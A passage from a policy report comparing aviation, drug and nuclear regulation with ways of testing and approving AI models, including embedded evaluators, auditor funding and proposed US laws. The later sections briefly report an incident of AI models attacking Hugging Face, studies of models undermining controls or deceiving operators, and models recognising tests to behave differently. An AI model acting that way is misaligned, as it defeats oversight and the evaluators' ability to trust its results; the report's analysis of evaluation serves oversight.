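Much of that training happens on the job. FAA engineers have traditionally started in the offices that certify aircraft, where they learn how a design can go wrong, and later moved into senior posts writing policy. The unions PASS, NATCA and AFSCME warned that delegating more certification work would take away this experience, and said the managers planning the change could not explain how engineers would learn instead. Delegation may therefore ease a shortage of engineers now but leave the FAA with fewer people who can supervise the manufacturers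 later.

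## Relying on another country's approval

A regulator that is short of experts can also use another country's work. Companies sell the same aircraft, medicines and cars in dozens of countries, and would otherwise have to prove the same things to each government.

### Four forms of cooperation

Under mutual recognition, countries accept each other's approvals or inspections as their own. With reliance, a regulator uses a foreign assessment as evidence but makes its own decision. In validation, a second regulator's engineers check selected parts of a design that a foreign regulator has already approved. In a joint review, regulators assess an application together, and each then makes its own decision. The table lists these arrangements by how much judgment each country keeps, from least to most.

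| Form | What the second regulator does | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual recognition | Accepts the foreign result | UN vehicle approvals; US–EU drug-factory inspections |
| Reliance | Reads the foreign assessment, then decides | Britain's 2024 route for drugs |
| Validation | Checks selected parts of the design | Aircraft approvals between the FAA and Europe |
| Joint review | Assesses the application alongside the others | Project Orbis, for cancer drugs |

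Under a 1958 UN agreement, if one government approves a headlamp or a braking system, the other countries that apply the same UN regulation must accept the approval. The United States has not joined because its manufacturers certify their own vehicles, so NHTSA has no approvals to exchange. In 1998 the United States did join a parallel agreement, which sets common technical rules but does not require countries to accept foreign approvals.

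The United States and the European Union recognise each other's inspections of drug factories, but not each other's drug approvals. The arrangement began operating in November 2017. By July 2019 the FDA had assessed the inspectorates of all 28 countries then in the EU and found them capable. An FDA inspector who doesn't have to visit a factory in Ireland can visit one in India instead. Recognition suits factory inspections because both sides apply similar manufacturing rules, and each examined the other's inspectors before trusting them.

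Britain's International Recognition Procedure, which opened in January 2024, is a form of reliance despite its name. A company whose drug is already approved in the EU, the United States or one of five other countries can submit that regulator's assessment. The British regulator aims to decide within 60 days, or 110 for more complicated cases, and it can still refuse. But 60 days leaves little time to reanalyse patient data, so Britain may repeat the FDA's mistakes. If the FDA accepts weaker evidence, such as one main trial instead of two, British patients may be affected too.

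Project Orbis, which the FDA started in 2019, lets several countries review a cancer drug at about the same time. Australia and Canada took part in the first review. This saves less work than recognizing another country's approval, but reviewers can raise doubts before any of the countries has approved the drug.

Under the US–EU aircraft agreement published by the FAA, the manufacturer's home authority certifies the design first. The other authority must then use a validation process, which for "basic" applications is close to mutual recognition. Sassofia (2026), an aviation training firm, explains that EASA, the European agency, issues its certificate for these applications based solely on the home authority's certificate, without a technical examination. The FAA's *Country Specific Steps to Obtain EASA Type Certificate* (2019) allowed 20 working days for this.

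### The argument for reliance

Relying on another country's approval saves companies and governments from duplicating work, and it gives small countries access to expertise they could not afford themselves. New Zealand could hardly employ enough test pilots and software engineers to examine every airliner that lands there. Its staff are more useful overseeing its own airlines, because no foreign regulator will do that for it.

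Agreements to accept another country's approvals usually rest on a judgment about its system as a whole. The FAA's procedures with Britain, published by Britain's aviation regulator, the CAA, describe the two countries' certification systems as "sufficiently equivalent or compatible in structure and performance". A good system can still approve a bad aircraft, so a country that relies on foreign approvals also assumes that the first regulator's errors are rare or that another country will catch them.

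Suppose the first regulator misses a dangerous flaw in one design out of 50, and three foreign regulators each have an even chance of finding it. If all three check independently, the flaw gets past everyone in one design out of 400 (1/50 × 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2). If all three accept the first regulator's approval, the rate stays at one in 50. It could also stay near one in 50 if they check but use the same company list of new features to choose what to examine.

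Thalidomide shows what a country can gain by not relying on other countries. If the FDA had taken the drug's wide use in Europe as proof of safety, Frances Kelsey would have had no reason to delay Merrell's application.

### How other countries accepted the 737 MAX

EASA validated the MAX in March 2017, the same month the FAA certified it. According to EASA's *Boeing 737 MAX Return to Service Report* (2021), its team concentrated on the new features it was told about and on areas where European and American rules differed. It looked closely at the new engines, the electronically controlled spoilers and the cockpit displays. But nobody had adequately presented MCAS, the software involved in both crashes, to EASA as new or critical, so EASA's check had the same weakness as the FAA's.

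Canada approved the aircraft in June 2017 while its own staff still had questions, which they had set out in two "concern papers", one about how to identify a stall. The House of Commons of Canada's *A Study of Aircraft Certification in Canada in Light of Two Incidents* quotes a paragraph from both papers, which stated that Boeing wanted approval in June to meet its delivery commitments, so the department would leave the questions open "to avoid delivery delays to our operators". An official told the committee that delivery dates help staff set priorities but do not necessarily constrain them.

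The question about stalls concerned the kind of flying that Boeing had first designed MCAS for, though answering it might not have exposed MCAS's reliance on a single sensor. In a hearing transcript on openparliament.ca, a member of parliament recalled Transport Canada officials saying they had not tested MCAS because they were satisfied with the explanation they were given and had no reason to question it.

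In an evaluation published in January 2018, Brazil's regulator, ANAC, identified differences between the MAX and earlier 737s and required pilots to have MCAS training before the aircraft could enter service in Brazil. A foreign authority could evidently learn that MCAS mattered to pilots. But the evaluation led to a training requirement, and Brazil still accepted the design.

Meanwhile, regulators were planning to check each other's work less. Aviation Today's *EASA, FAA Sign Reach Milestone in Validation Improvement Road Map* (2017) reported that in September 2017 EASA and the FAA agreed to accept more of each other's approvals automatically, including all repair designs. Another Canadian member of parliament, quoted on openparliament.ca, said that Transport Canada signed a plan with the FAA in November 2018, after the Lion Air crash, to "reduce, if not eliminate" in-depth technical work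 by the validating authority.

### Who grounded the aircraft

After the first crash, EASA adopted the FAA's emergency instructions for pilots on the day the FAA issued them. After the second, on 10 March 2019, other countries acted before the FAA did. China grounded its MAX aircraft on 11 March, and EASA stopped all MAX flights in Europe on 12 March. The FAA still said it saw no safety problem, and Fortune (2019) noted that Britain and Australia had broken with convention by not following it. Canada, Brazil and finally the United States grounded the MAX on 13 March.

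China may have had mixed motives for grounding the 737 MAX, since it was in a trade dispute with the United States. The South China Morning Post's *China taking lead to ground Boeing 737 MAX 8 signals challenge* treated the decision as a challenge to American authority in aviation. EASA grounded the plane because the evidence pointed to similar causes in the two crashes. Foreign regulators caught the FAA's error only after 346 people had died.

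### What Europe examined for itself

EASA then spent more than 20 months on its own review. Besides MCAS, it checked the rest of the flight controls, the autopilot and the cockpit alerts for similar weaknesses. Its pilots flew the MAX and confirmed that it needed MCAS to comply fully with the handling rules but remained stable without it.

The review found problems that had nothing to do with MCAS's software:

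- Damage to a single bundle of wires could have moved the tail without any command from the pilots, so Boeing had to separate the wiring.
- Pilots faced too much work when their airspeed readings became unreliable, so EASA required a simpler procedure.
- Boeing had not suitably tested how sensor failures would affect certain high-precision approaches. EASA ran its own simulator tests and then banned those approaches in Europe.
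- In some failure scenarios, EASA's pilots got different results in the simulator from those Boeing had recorded.

EASA also reviewed Boeing's hazard assessments for six systems. It found no unsafe condition in them, but doubted that Boeing had followed accepted practice. It concluded that the faults in how Boeing developed MCAS "were not an isolated case".

Patrick Ky, EASA's director, said the agency had done its own testing, in the air and in simulators, and "did not rely on others to do this for us", according to AIN's *EASA Clears Boeing 737 Max for Return to Service* (2021). The one exception was its testing of a particular failure, for which it relied partly on other authorities' tests because the pandemic had limited its pilots' access to Boeing's simulator. EASA planned to finish that testing after the MAX returned to service.

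The review is good evidence that a second regulator can find what the first one missed, but weaker evidence that ordinary validation would have caught MCAS, because by 2019 the reviewers already knew to examine it. The review also took far longer than a regulator could spend on every imported aircraft. Europe let the MAX fly again in January 2021, about ten weeks after the FAA did.

Ky told the European Parliament that month that EASA had been doing less and less on projects the FAA had approved, but said "we have stopped this trend", according to The National's *Europe pledges closer scrutiny of future US jets*. EASA would also examine Canadian and Brazilian designs more closely. Travel Weekly reported Ky's warning that the closer scrutiny would delay certification. The Canadian committee wanted Transport Canada to settle all significant concerns before approving an aircraft, which the regulator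 had not done with the MAX.

### The Gulfstream dispute

Canada's extra caution soon led to a dispute with the United States. On 29 January 2026 President Trump accused Canada of wrongly refusing to certify four Gulfstream business jets. He threatened to decertify all Canadian-built aircraft and to put a 50 per cent tariff on those sold in the United States. More than 5,400 Canadian-built planes and helicopters were registered in the United States, but White House officials later said the threat applied only to new aircraft, according to CJME, a Canadian radio station.

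The delay involved a real safety question. Water in jet fuel can freeze and block the fuel system, and Gulfstream had not finished testing for this on its G700 and G800. The FAA certified both models anyway, under an exemption that runs to the end of 2026. EASA and Britain accepted similar terms (Faust, 2026, *Canadian aircraft decertification*). Transport Canada objected that draining water from the tanks every day would not remove water dissolved in the fuel, and pressed for full-scale tests.

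Transport Canada certified all four models in February, within four weeks of the threat. The transport minister denied any political influence, but John Gradek, who teaches aviation management at McGill University, told The Canadian Press' *Fact File* (2026) that the department's hesitation ended after Trump's post. Gulfstream had until the end of June to complete its certification tests, so Canada may have approved the G700 and G800 before seeing the results it had asked for. Earlier in February, the department had mentioned a trade aim alongside safety, saying it wanted to protect safety "while maintaining market access on both sides of the border", according to Bloomberg Government's *Canada Seeks to Resolve Gulfstream Dispute After Trump Threat* (2026).

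The timing is suspicious but does not prove that Canada gave in. Gulfstream may have supplied new evidence, or the staff may have decided that the European and American conditions were good enough. Transport Canada could clear this up by publishing its reasons, as a governance professor quoted by CJME urged.

Trump suspected that Canada was protecting Bombardier, Gulfstream's Montreal rival. This is possible in principle, because any country that keeps the right to check a foreign product can also use that right to keep the product out. But his later claim that Canada had refused to certify the jets for ten years was wrong, because the FAA certified the oldest of the four only in 2018.

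American law lets the FAA withdraw a certificate when safety or the public interest in air commerce requires it, so a trade dispute is a doubtful reason to do so. Gradek told Fortune (2026) that decertifying aircraft over trade would be unprecedented. The pressure continued after the jets were approved. ABC News reported in *Trump threatens Canadian jetmaker Bombardier, which has an extensive US footprint* (2026) that in September Trump threatened to ban Bombardier's sales unless it built aircraft in the United States.

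As part of trade negotiations, the United States and the EU said in August 2025 that they intended to recognise each other's car standards. If the EU accepted American cars on that basis, it would be relying on the manufacturer's own certificate.

### Reactor reviews

Nuclear regulators have been more cautious about accepting foreign decisions. The NRC and its Canadian counterpart agreed in 2019 to cooperate on advanced reactors, and Britain's regulator joined them in March 2024. They share analysis and work together on particular technical questions, but each issues its own licences.

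The best test so far is the BWRX-300, a small reactor that utilities in Ontario and Tennessee both want to build. Canada licensed construction of the first one in April 2025, and the Tennessee Valley Authority applied to the NRC for a construction permit the next month. The Canadian licence left some questions open for the NRC, because it requires the builder to stop at certain points until the Canadian regulator is satisfied with further evidence.

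In September 2025 the American and British governments went further and agreed that each country's regulator could use the other's safety assessments. They aimed to cut reviews from three or four years to about two. It will be hard to tell how much of any time saved comes from cooperation, because the NRC had already approved NuScale's second design in less than two years and now has an 18-month limit for new reactors.

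Test results and calculations are the easiest parts of a reactor review to share, because cooling water behaves the same way in every country. Legal conclusions are harder to share because the laws differ. The NRC mainly checks whether a design meets its rules, while British law also requires the company to reduce risks as far as is reasonably practicable. A reactor could meet the NRC's rules and still need another safety system in Britain.

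## Who tests AI models, with what access and whose money

Britain can rely on an FDA assessment of a drug because American law required the company to give the FDA its evidence. AI developers don't need approval from any American agency to release a model, so governments and outside researchers mostly see what the developers choose to show them. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues conclude in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) that independent evaluation still depends on the goodwill of a few companies.

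### Developers, government institutes and outside evaluators

Developers choose most of the tests, run them, judge the results and decide whether to release the model. Their safety staff, like Boeing's unit members, judge their own employer's product. But unit members apply the FAA's rules and the FAA can reverse their findings, while safety staff at AI companies mostly apply company policy and executives can overrule their results.

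Two government bodies, CAISI in the United States and the UK AI Security Institute, also test models under voluntary agreements. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes the company as among the first to sign them. The institutes' work is closest to that of the EPA's laboratory in Ann Arbor or the NRC staff who recalculate a reactor design. Their job is easier than the NRC's in one way, because they can run the actual product. But an AI developer can decline to provide its model for testing and can release it despite a bad result, whereas a carmaker must submit to the EPA's tests and can't sell a car that fails them.

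Private evaluators do the rest of the testing. Before releasing GPT-5 in 2025, OpenAI gave outside laboratories early checkpoints, or saved versions of the model, and let them apply their own methods. The tests included one by METR, a non-profit that measures the length of tasks that models can complete, and one by SecureBio on knowledge of virology.

The obvious precedent for outside AI testing is the auditor hired by the company it audits, but some AI evaluators refuse the company's money. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that METR has said it takes no funding from leading AI companies. The company still decides what the evaluator may see and whether to invite it back, which can encourage leniency even without a fee.

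Until recently, evaluators often saw only a model's final checkpoint, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests at that stage could not have caught the problem behind the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI software, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Such a test is like inspecting a finished aircraft without seeing how the manufacturer designed it. A model can also do harm inside its developer before release, and much of the risk depends on how well the developer monitors it. Apollo, a private evaluator, had an interest in the conclusion because it was preparing to offer the deeper testing it recommends, but the argument is sound.

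### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" to the company. OpenAI's Sam Altman then made a similar pledge. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), METR's team began receiving this access in October. Sizov (2026), summarising the terms for the Ukrainian news site InternetUA, reports that six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes, but it can remove information in a few categories set in advance, such as customer data and model architecture.

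Anthropic compared its arrangement with METR to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, and the NRC's resident inspectors are a similar precedent. METR's daily access is similar, but it lacks their legal power. A plant's owner can't send the NRC's inspectors away, and the NRC can shut the reactor down, whereas METR is at Anthropic by invitation. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it isn't, because METR has too few staff, too little independence and no authority that Anthropic can't revoke.

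That verdict is right about authority but too harsh about independence, because METR has publicly disagreed with Anthropic. Early in 2026, Anthropic argued that its models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported this claim. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepted that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

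But readers can't check much of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing details that could help other developers move faster. For this assessment it could redact any non-public information, a much broader right than it had announced for the embedded team. METR could at least describe the redactions, which Boeing's expert panel usually couldn't do with proprietary documents.

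OpenAI has been more restrictive. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says six Apollo staff will spend four months inside OpenAI, investigating whether models try to undermine the controls on them. Apollo can't publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, but Apollo may say if OpenAI refuses to confirm something.

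Transluce, a non-profit laboratory, agreed to a six-week pilot assessment with OpenAI, starting in early December. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, OpenAI approves the staff, decides on each request for more access, and can ask for redactions. Transluce says it does not have employee-level access. It may study at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it can't publish results about such models. Its complete report will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

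Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the terms fall short of Altman's pledge. He adds that Goodfire seems to be doing contract work, since its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported on 4 December that the limits on Apollo's access might prevent it from reaching a firm conclusion. An inconclusive result would be useful if Apollo publishes it, because a company should not be able to treat missing evidence as a pass.

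Testers' personal ties to AI companies are another problem. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Curi reports that the husband of a lead investigator of the Hugging Face incident joined the board of OpenAI's foundation, which METR says happened after the investigation ended. People in the field reply that it has always been small, and that former developers know best how to test a model. The FDA has similar ties to drug companies, but it has far more staff to check a colleague's work.

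*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four levels of assurance, which describe how much an audit can establish. It places the best practice as of January 2026 at the first level, where auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. The second level requires more non-public information and a look at the whole company. An audit at the fourth level could rule out serious deception by the company, but nobody yet knows how to do one. The METR team at Anthropic probably comes closer to the second level than earlier evaluators did.

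### What nine other industries suggest

The nine regimes Stein and colleagues studied cover aircraft, medical software, company accounts, financial products, radio devices, large online platforms, and cybersecurity at nuclear plants, power grids and defence contractors. They rated seven features of each industry and its audits as low, medium or high.

Public bodies tended to do more of the auditing where harm could be severe, where claims were hard to verify, and where a few companies dominated the market. Stein and colleagues think AI may have all three features. They propose that public bodies, or specialists appointed by them, run the tests that need access to a model's inner workings. Private auditors could examine company governance and most security practices, and run simpler tests that need only the model's answers. In the embedded arrangements, companies have instead given the inside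 access to private groups.

The study's recommendations are more definite than its scores. On a scale from one to three, nuclear cybersecurity averaged 2.66, aviation 2.43 and accounting 1.43. AI could score between 1.7 and 2.86, so it might belong near accounting or above every other industry in the study. The comparison therefore supports government testing only if one already believes AI's risks are severe.

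Some of the measurements are also crude. Stein and colleagues judged the uncertainty of a risk partly by the length of the international standards on it. They measured aviation's market concentration using airlines, but the regime they studied certifies aircraft, which far fewer companies make.

The study acknowledges that it did not measure whether any of the regimes worked. It assumed that a regime is effective when its auditors suit the conditions of the industry. It describes well what governments have chosen to do, but it classes the FAA as heavily involved, and the FAA still misunderstood MCAS.

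Stein and colleagues estimated how many people a government would need by scaling the number of public staff in each regime to an American AI industry with revenue of $25 billion.

| Regime | Public staff | Scaled to the AI industry |
|---|---|---|
| Aviation | 1,800 | 600–900 |
| Medical devices | 1,200 | 100–200 |
| Nuclear cybersecurity | 40 | 1,250–2,000 |

They concluded that a country like the United States may need hundreds of people, and called the figures a first approximation. The highest estimate multiplies a team of 40 by a factor of 31 to 50. Revenue is also a poor guide to how much testing is needed, because a developer can double its sales without releasing another model.

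### Staff, pay and place in government

The UK institute had more than 100 technical staff in 2025, at the bottom of that range. CAISI's predecessor was smaller, and Congress allowed it up to $10 million in 2024, less than NHTSA now spends on enforcement. By comparison, the FAA's certification service has more than 1,300 people and the FDA's drug centre has nearly 5,000.

Those agencies oversee far more companies, so the totals exaggerate the difference. If the UK institute divided 100 people among six leading developers, each developer would get about 17. The FAA's office for Boeing had 47 people, and the government's auditors still considered it thinly staffed. METR's team at Anthropic has six people, although Stein and colleagues expected that investigating a single threat could take up to 12.

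CAISI also has trouble matching industry pay. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), where the highest ordinary salaries are about the same as on the General Schedule, and therefore lower than the FDA can pay some scientists under the Cures Act. In 2025 the UK institute advertised packages of up to £145,000 for researchers, which is generous for the British civil service but well below what leading AI companies offer. Kalkar and colleagues suggest that the body overseeing private evaluators could be outside government, partly to avoid salary caps and political changes.

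The UK institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which, like CAISI's parent department, promotes the technology its institute tests. Neither institute licenses AI models, so the conflict of interest is milder than it was at the Atomic Energy Commission. Two federal proposals would have CAISI or its parent department decide who may audit developers. If Congress gave CAISI that power, the conflict would become more serious.

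### The new laws on private verification

An independent verification organisation (IVO) is a private body designated by government to assess AI systems. Several states have passed laws on IVOs or similar auditors since the spring of 2026, and members of Congress have proposed others. The table draws on the survey by Kalkar and colleagues.

| Measure | Status | Who must undergo an assessment | Who approves the assessors |
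|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 | Enacted September 2026 | Nobody | State Government Operations Agency |
| Connecticut HB 5222 | Enacted May 2026 | Nobody; a pilot with up to five IVOs | State Department of Consumer Protection |
| Illinois SB 315 | Enacted July 2026 | Large frontier developers, yearly from 2028 | Not specified |
| Great American AI Act | Discussion draft, June 2026 | Developers of frontier models, twice a year | Mainly CAISI |
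| FRONTIER AI Act | Introduced July 2026 | Very large frontier developers, twice a year | Commerce Department |

In California, an organisation earns the designation by showing expertise, independence and documented methods. The state does not require developers to use these approved evaluators. A companion law requires AI auditors to register by 2029. In Connecticut, a company that passes can use the result to support its case in a civil lawsuit. This gives companies a reason to volunteer, but it could also lead them to look for the most lenient IVO.

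Of the three states, only Illinois requires audits, which must cover catastrophic risks. Auditors must be competent and financially independent of the developers, but the law names no agency to approve them. Accountants generally count as independent of a company that pays their fee, so the independence requirement may not stop a developer from choosing and paying its auditor.

The federal Great American AI Act would override some state AI laws and protect IVOs from lawsuits except for wilful misconduct. That protection might encourage more organisations to become IVOs, but it would remove one of the few penalties for a careless audit.

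Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, wants a larger role for the government. Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) reports that under her framework, NIST would set safety standards, the government and outside groups would test models continuously, and independent auditors would confirm that developers complied. A committee aide suggested that government experts might test whether a model can help design a biological or nuclear weapon, while outside groups might test whether AI agents deceive their operators. This division is sensible because officials already hold the secrets needed for weapons tests. The framework has no legislative text yet, and the penalties are still undecided.

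The White House has preferred to let the industry regulate itself. Companies pledged in a voluntary agreement with the administration to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

Kalkar and colleagues object that most of these measures focus on a few developers and on catastrophes. They want IVOs to examine AI in use as well, for example in a school or when an employer screens job applicants. They work for organisations that evaluate AI, so they could gain from a wider market. Their technical point is still fair, because a laboratory finding about a model may not hold after a school has built a tutor on it.

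### Who should pay the auditor

The best evidence on how payment affects auditors comes from an experiment on factory pollution in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories there had to hire private auditors, who measured their emissions and reported to the state regulator. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year trial with 473 factories. The researchers randomly assigned 233 to a new system, while the others kept choosing and paying their own auditors.

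Under the new system, the researchers assigned auditors to plants at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Other engineers repeated the measurements at a random sample of plants. In the second year, auditors also earned more for accurate readings.

Auditors under the old system reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, such as soot and dust, but the repeat measurements put the true figure at 59 per cent. Auditors under the new system were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a plant complied, and the plants they audited cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. The researchers changed several things at once, so the trial does not show how much each change contributed.

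A central fund would suit AI reasonably well. Kalkar and colleagues propose that developers pay compulsory fees into a common fund, whose administrator would choose and pay the IVOs. The fees need to be compulsory because, if five developers contributed equally, any one of them could otherwise threaten the whole system by withholding a fifth of the money. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI for its six-week pilot, so it doesn't rely on the developer's money, but in the long run this arrangement depends on donors or other income.

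Random assignment would be harder for AI than it was in Gujarat, which had hundreds of plants and many auditors who could all measure smoke. Suppose five groups were available to evaluate a leading AI model, but two had close ties to its developer and one lacked the right expertise. The administrator could choose only between the remaining two, and the developer would soon know both well. Kalkar and colleagues would instead match IVOs to the work by skill and rotate them where several qualify. Until there are more evaluators, stopping developers from choosing their own evaluators matters more than making the choice random.

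Repeat tests may be even easier with AI than with factories, because a chimney's emissions vary from day to day, while a second team can run the same questions on the same saved model. Repeating a test works for capabilities that can be scored, but it works less well for judging whether a company's safeguards are adequate, because no instrument can measure that.

Paying evaluators for accuracy is difficult. Kalkar and colleagues oppose paying them more for finding more failures, because that would reward false alarms. They suggest mixing simulated cases into evaluators' ordinary work without telling them which cases are simulated. For instance, an administrator could give evaluators a model with a known hidden fault and see who finds it.

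CAISI and the UK institute could run the repeat tests, since neither needs developers' fees. They would need the same model and much the same access as the first evaluator. Re-testing worked in Gujarat because the factories had to let the second team in.

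## Whether AI models could be approved as drugs are

CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute can test an AI model, but they can't keep it off the market. In May 2026 Kevin Hassett, director of the White House's National Economic Council, suggested that the American government might take on that power. He said the administration was considering an executive order on models that could expose security flaws. Companies would release the models "after they've been proven safe, just like an FDA drug", according to Bloomberg Government's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026). A month earlier, Anthropic had announced that its new model, Mythos, was exceptionally good at hacking.

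### What followed Hassett's remark

On 2 June, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). He had cancelled the signing of a first draft an hour before it was due, on the grounds that it might slow innovation, according to Tech Policy Press. The order tells security agencies to develop a classified test of AI models' hacking ability. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models". Their developers may then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners.

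The order does not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Tech Policy Press points out that the May draft had the same exclusion. The administration had therefore ruled out drug-style approval within about three weeks of Hassett's remark.

Ten days after the signing, the government nevertheless forced Anthropic to withdraw two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using them. It relaxed the controls on 30 June, after working with Anthropic to ensure what the Commerce Secretary called Fable's "alignment" with American interests (Fortune (2026)).

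On 26 June, while those controls were still in force, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners, at the government's request. CAISI tested the model. In July, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the administration had given OpenAI a "green light" for general release. A White House official replied that "no such permission is required or granted".

The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the export controls made the framework voluntary in name only. OpenAI had seen what could happen to a company that released a model the government disliked. But this arrangement falls well short of drug approval, because a drug company knows what evidence to submit and can challenge a refusal in court. The White House finished its framework in August but had not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White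 House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

The administration has since relied on pledges. Six companies signed a voluntary safety accord in September, and a White House task force has given developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. Senator Adam Schiff, a Democrat, has made the proposal that is now closest to Hassett's comparison. His MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model (Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*).

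### The case for approval

*An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) defines approval regulation as the power to require a company to test its product, combined with the power to decide from the results whether the company may take the next step, such as selling it. Companies follow the FDA's rules on trials because they need its approval. They also test more than they otherwise would, since the regulator usually wants more proof than they do. A company with other products in development has a further reason to keep the regulator's trust.

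The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) says regulation is potentially most powerful before a product is sold, because that is when companies have the most reason to comply. Large technology firms can treat later fines as a cost of business. The institute, a research group critical of the industry, adds that drug approval made companies find out how their products worked, and that AI rules could do the same. It takes no position on whether the United States needs a new AI agency. *Safe Before Sale* (2023), by Stein and Dunlop for the Ada Lovelace Institute in Britain, also draws on the FDA and would make developers responsible for proving safety.

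The most detailed plan, Salvador's *Certified Safe* (2024), follows the FAA more than the FDA. Before training a model with more than a set amount of computing power, a company would apply for permission, giving a timetable, its security measures and an estimate of how the model's abilities would develop. During training, the regulator would list requirements and the company would propose a test for each. If the finished model passed, the regulator would issue a card stating how the company could deploy it.

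Salvador argues that approving AI models as drugs are approved is practical because developers build models in similar stages and few can afford to build the largest ones. He also cites the FAA's record of only two deaths in American commercial aviation since 2010. That figure leaves out the two 737 MAX crashes, which involved foreign airlines.

Carpenter and Ezell are more doubtful that approval would suit AI. Carpenter has spent much of his career on drug regulation and also worked on the studies of FDA review deadlines. The two argue that approval works for drugs because the product and its maker are easy to identify, scientists can measure the main risks, and companies can't easily hide their trials. They find AI a weak fit because models are hard to define, nobody can put reliable probabilities on some of the harms, those harms may spread, and many organisations share the work. They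 don't reject approval outright, but they want governments to learn from other AI rules and better tests first.

The argument for approving AI models the way drugs are approved rests on five premises: that a model is a fixed product, that tests predict its behaviour, that it does no harm before release, that a wrong approval is worse than a delay, and that a regulator can judge the evidence.

### Whether a model is a fixed product

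A drug's active ingredient stays the same whoever prescribes it, but an AI model's abilities depend on the instructions, tools and computing time it gets. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in three sizes, with a setting for longer reasoning and a mode in which the model directs other agents. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* acknowledges that test scores can't cover everything people might do with a model, especially when they combine it with other software.

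The law can settle part of this by defining the product, as drug law did with its category of investigational new drugs. A regulator could approve a saved model together with its tools and safeguards, much as the FAA approves a whole aircraft and not just its engines. Copies of a saved model are also identical, whereas batches of a drug can differ.

Deciding which later changes need new approval is harder. A regulator that reviewed every new tool or safeguard would soon fall behind. If it let the developer decide which changes mattered, it would repeat the FAA's mistake with Boeing and MCAS.

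Drug-style approval suits open models least. Their developers publish the weights, the numbers that make up a model, so anyone can retrain the model or remove its safeguards. A regulator would therefore have to judge an open model by the most dangerous version someone could plausibly make from it. The White House framework excludes open models, according to Axios, although they are the ones a government could never withdraw after release.

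AI Now thinks FDA-style rules suit particular applications better than the general models they are built on. This makes sense for a program that looks for tumours in X-rays, because a regulator can check whether it finds them. But approving applications gives little protection against someone using a general model to break into a hospital's network, since the attacker doesn't need an approved application.

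### Whether tests predict behaviour in use

Drug regulators know many of the harms to look for, such as liver damage, and have statistical methods for estimating how often they occur. Carpenter and Ezell doubt that AI evaluators have anything comparable. Some of the AI harms that worry people most have never happened, so evaluators have no past cases from which to estimate their frequency.

A model may also behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested. Volkswagen deceived the EPA with software that had to detect only a few standard tests, but a model that can reason about its surroundings might recognise tests it has never seen before.

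A model's safety results can be misleading if it suspects that it is being tested more often in tests than in ordinary use. If it had this suspicion in 90 per cent of both safety tests and ordinary tasks, the suspicion would not help it to behave well only during tests. Evaluators can look for a difference by building tests from real tasks, and by comparing the model's behaviour when it mentions a test with its behaviour when it does not.

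Test awareness also makes a model's failures harder to interpret than its successes. A model that breaks into a well-defended network has shown that it can, whether or not it detected the test. A model that fails may lack the ability or may not have tried. Tests can therefore give a regulator good grounds for refusing approval, but weaker grounds for granting it.

Even a model that never recognised a test could pass and still cause harm. Suppose it does something dangerous once in 100,000 tasks. A regulator that ran 10,000 tests would have about a 90 per cent chance (e^−0.1) of seeing nothing wrong. If customers gave the model ten million tasks a day, it would do something dangerous about 100 times a day. Drug trials miss rare side effects in the same way, because they include too few patients.

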